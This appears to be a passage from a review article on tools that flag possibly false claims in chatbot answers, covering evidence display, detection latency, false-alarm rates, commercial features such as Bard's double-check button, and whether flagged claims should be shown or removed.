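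A green underline means only that the document contains the quoted words. One participant found some responses about hydrogen misleading and factually wrong, and another noticed outdated sources. An exact quotation from an outdated report would still get a green underline. If readers take green to mean "true", even a correct underline could make them more confident in a false claim.

Showing the retrieved evidence can help readers catch a detector's mistakes. Boonsanong and colleagues examined 30 sentences that their system had misjudged and traced 53% of the mistakes to poor evidence, 27% to badly extracted claims and 20% to wrong verdicts. In one case, the claim was about Java tea, a herbal remedy, but the retrieved passage was about kinds of black tea. Readers can dismiss that result immediately if the interface shows them the passage instead of only marking the sentence red.

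FACTS & EVIDENCE also lets readers exclude individual pages or whole categories, such as blogs, and recalculates the score. This is useful for a medical question, where a reader may want only scientific articles and government sites. But readers can also easily remove evidence that contradicts what they already believe.

### Claims are not always what readers question

Readers question things that a list of claims leaves out, even if an interface can match every claim to a phrase. Before building U-Lens, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight anything uncertain in long responses. The participants marked words, sentences and whole passages, and sometimes the relation between two statements. One asked how a response could say that something had been observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. A detector that checks the two dates separately might find support for both, so the reader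 needs an explanation of how they fit together.

U-Lens uses a language model to look for such conflicts. It ranks them by the model's confidence that it has found one, but ranks other text by an estimated probability of error. The two scores measure different things, so a high rank does not always mean that the text is probably false.

People also care more about some claims than others. In the interviews for RELIC, one person said they would distrust a whole biography if the model seemed unsure of the subject's profession. A detector that scores every claim separately gives the profession no extra weight, although an error there may affect everything that follows.

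### Scores that arrive too late

Speed matters more in a chat than in a benchmark. VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check an average response, and by then many people will have finished reading it. If coloured highlights appear only after that, readers have to go back to text they may already have accepted. Comparing several answers to the same question avoids searching, but the model has to generate the extra answers. HILL sends at least four extra requests to the model for each answer.

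Faster methods need more access to the model. U-Lens and the entity probes avoid waiting for a search by using token probabilities or activations from the original generation, which commercial services often do not provide. U-Lens still uses additional models to find relations and write explanations. Mei and colleagues measured how long people took to check a response, but they prepared the responses in advance, so their study does not show how people would react to waiting for the marks.

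### False alarms use up attention

Suppose an answer contains 25 claims, one of them false, and a detector catches 80% of false claims but also flags 10% of true ones. On average, it will flag 3.2 claims per answer, 2.4 of them true, so only a quarter of its flags will be right.

These flags can still save work. In the U-Lens study, each check took about 2.65 minutes with the system's help. At that speed, checking all 25 claims would take 66 minutes, while checking 3.2 would take between eight and nine. The reader saves almost an hour but accepts a 20% chance of missing the error. That may be too risky for a legal document, but few people would spend even eight minutes checking the answer to a casual question.

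The flags are weak evidence of whether an answer contains an error. An answer whose 25 claims are all true would get 2.5 flags on average, nearly as many as the answer with an error. If false alarms occur independently, about 93% of correct answers of this length would have at least one flag. To leave half of them unmarked, the detector would have to flag no more than about 2.7% of true claims, and at that threshold it would catch fewer errors.

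This problem is hard to see in experiments with many errors. On Do and Geyer's biographies, where 43% of claims were false, the same detector's flags would be right 86% of the time. But a reader who sees three false alarms for every real error may learn to ignore the flags.

### What have companies offered?

Citations are the main tool that chatbots give the public for checking answers. Warren and colleagues name ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples, and note that citations can misrepresent a source or refer to one that does not exist. Do and Geyer mention that ChatGPT has also carried a general warning that it can make mistakes. Citations give readers somewhere to check and the warning applies equally to every sentence, but neither feature scores individual claims.

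Users seem only partly satisfied. In Warren and colleagues' May 2025 survey, 10% of regular users said that chatbots gave them "very much" the information they needed to judge whether a response was trustworthy, and 43% said "somewhat". Interviewees wanted to see the exact passage behind a claim, and some had followed links to websites that did not exist.

Google tried something closer to claim-level scoring in September 2023, when it added a button to its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, that compared statements in a response with search results. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found either different content or nothing relevant. Users therefore couldn't tell from the orange alone whether a source contradicted a claim or the search had failed.

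Developers have had more options. In 2024, Amazon introduced a check that compares a response with a supplied source and can block the response if it scores too low. Microsoft introduced one that finds unsupported text, and later added automatic correction. Companies also sell the verifiers on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard and GauntletScore. These tools can work without showing users a score. Companies change these features often, so the announcements from 2023 and 2024 may not match what they offer in late 2026.

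### Should readers see the scores at all?

Do and Geyer argue for keeping doubtful claims out of the response. In ordinary conversation, people expect speakers not to say what they believe is false. Do and Geyer cite an earlier study in which a tool highlighted parts of its own output that users would probably need to edit, and some users did not understand why it had shown them its mistakes. A system that detects a possible error could instead search again, correct the claim or leave it out.

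False alarms do less harm when a fast detector is used only to select claims for a slower verifier to check. If the detector flags three claims in a 25-claim answer, the verifier can search for evidence on those three instead of all 25. If two of the flags are wrong, the system has run two unnecessary searches, but the reader has lost no time. A detector too unreliable to show to readers could still be useful in this role, although the verifier would not check the errors that the detector missed.

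The case is weaker if the system deletes whatever the detector flags. At the rates used above, it would remove three true claims for every false one. The reader would not know what was missing and could not correct the mistake. Do and Geyer found that people rated the shortened biographies about as complete and coherent as the originals, but the raters knew almost nothing about the subjects. Do and Geyer say their findings do not apply to flawed or biased systems, or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

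Hiding detected errors from users may also make it harder for them to learn when a model tends to fail. Do and Geyer asked people how well they understood when the system's answers might be wrong. The average rating was 3.69 out of 5 with false claims highlighted, 3.12 with them removed and 2.97 with them made vague. These differences could be due to chance, but the trust ratings showed the opposite pattern and were highest for the two versions that hid the errors.
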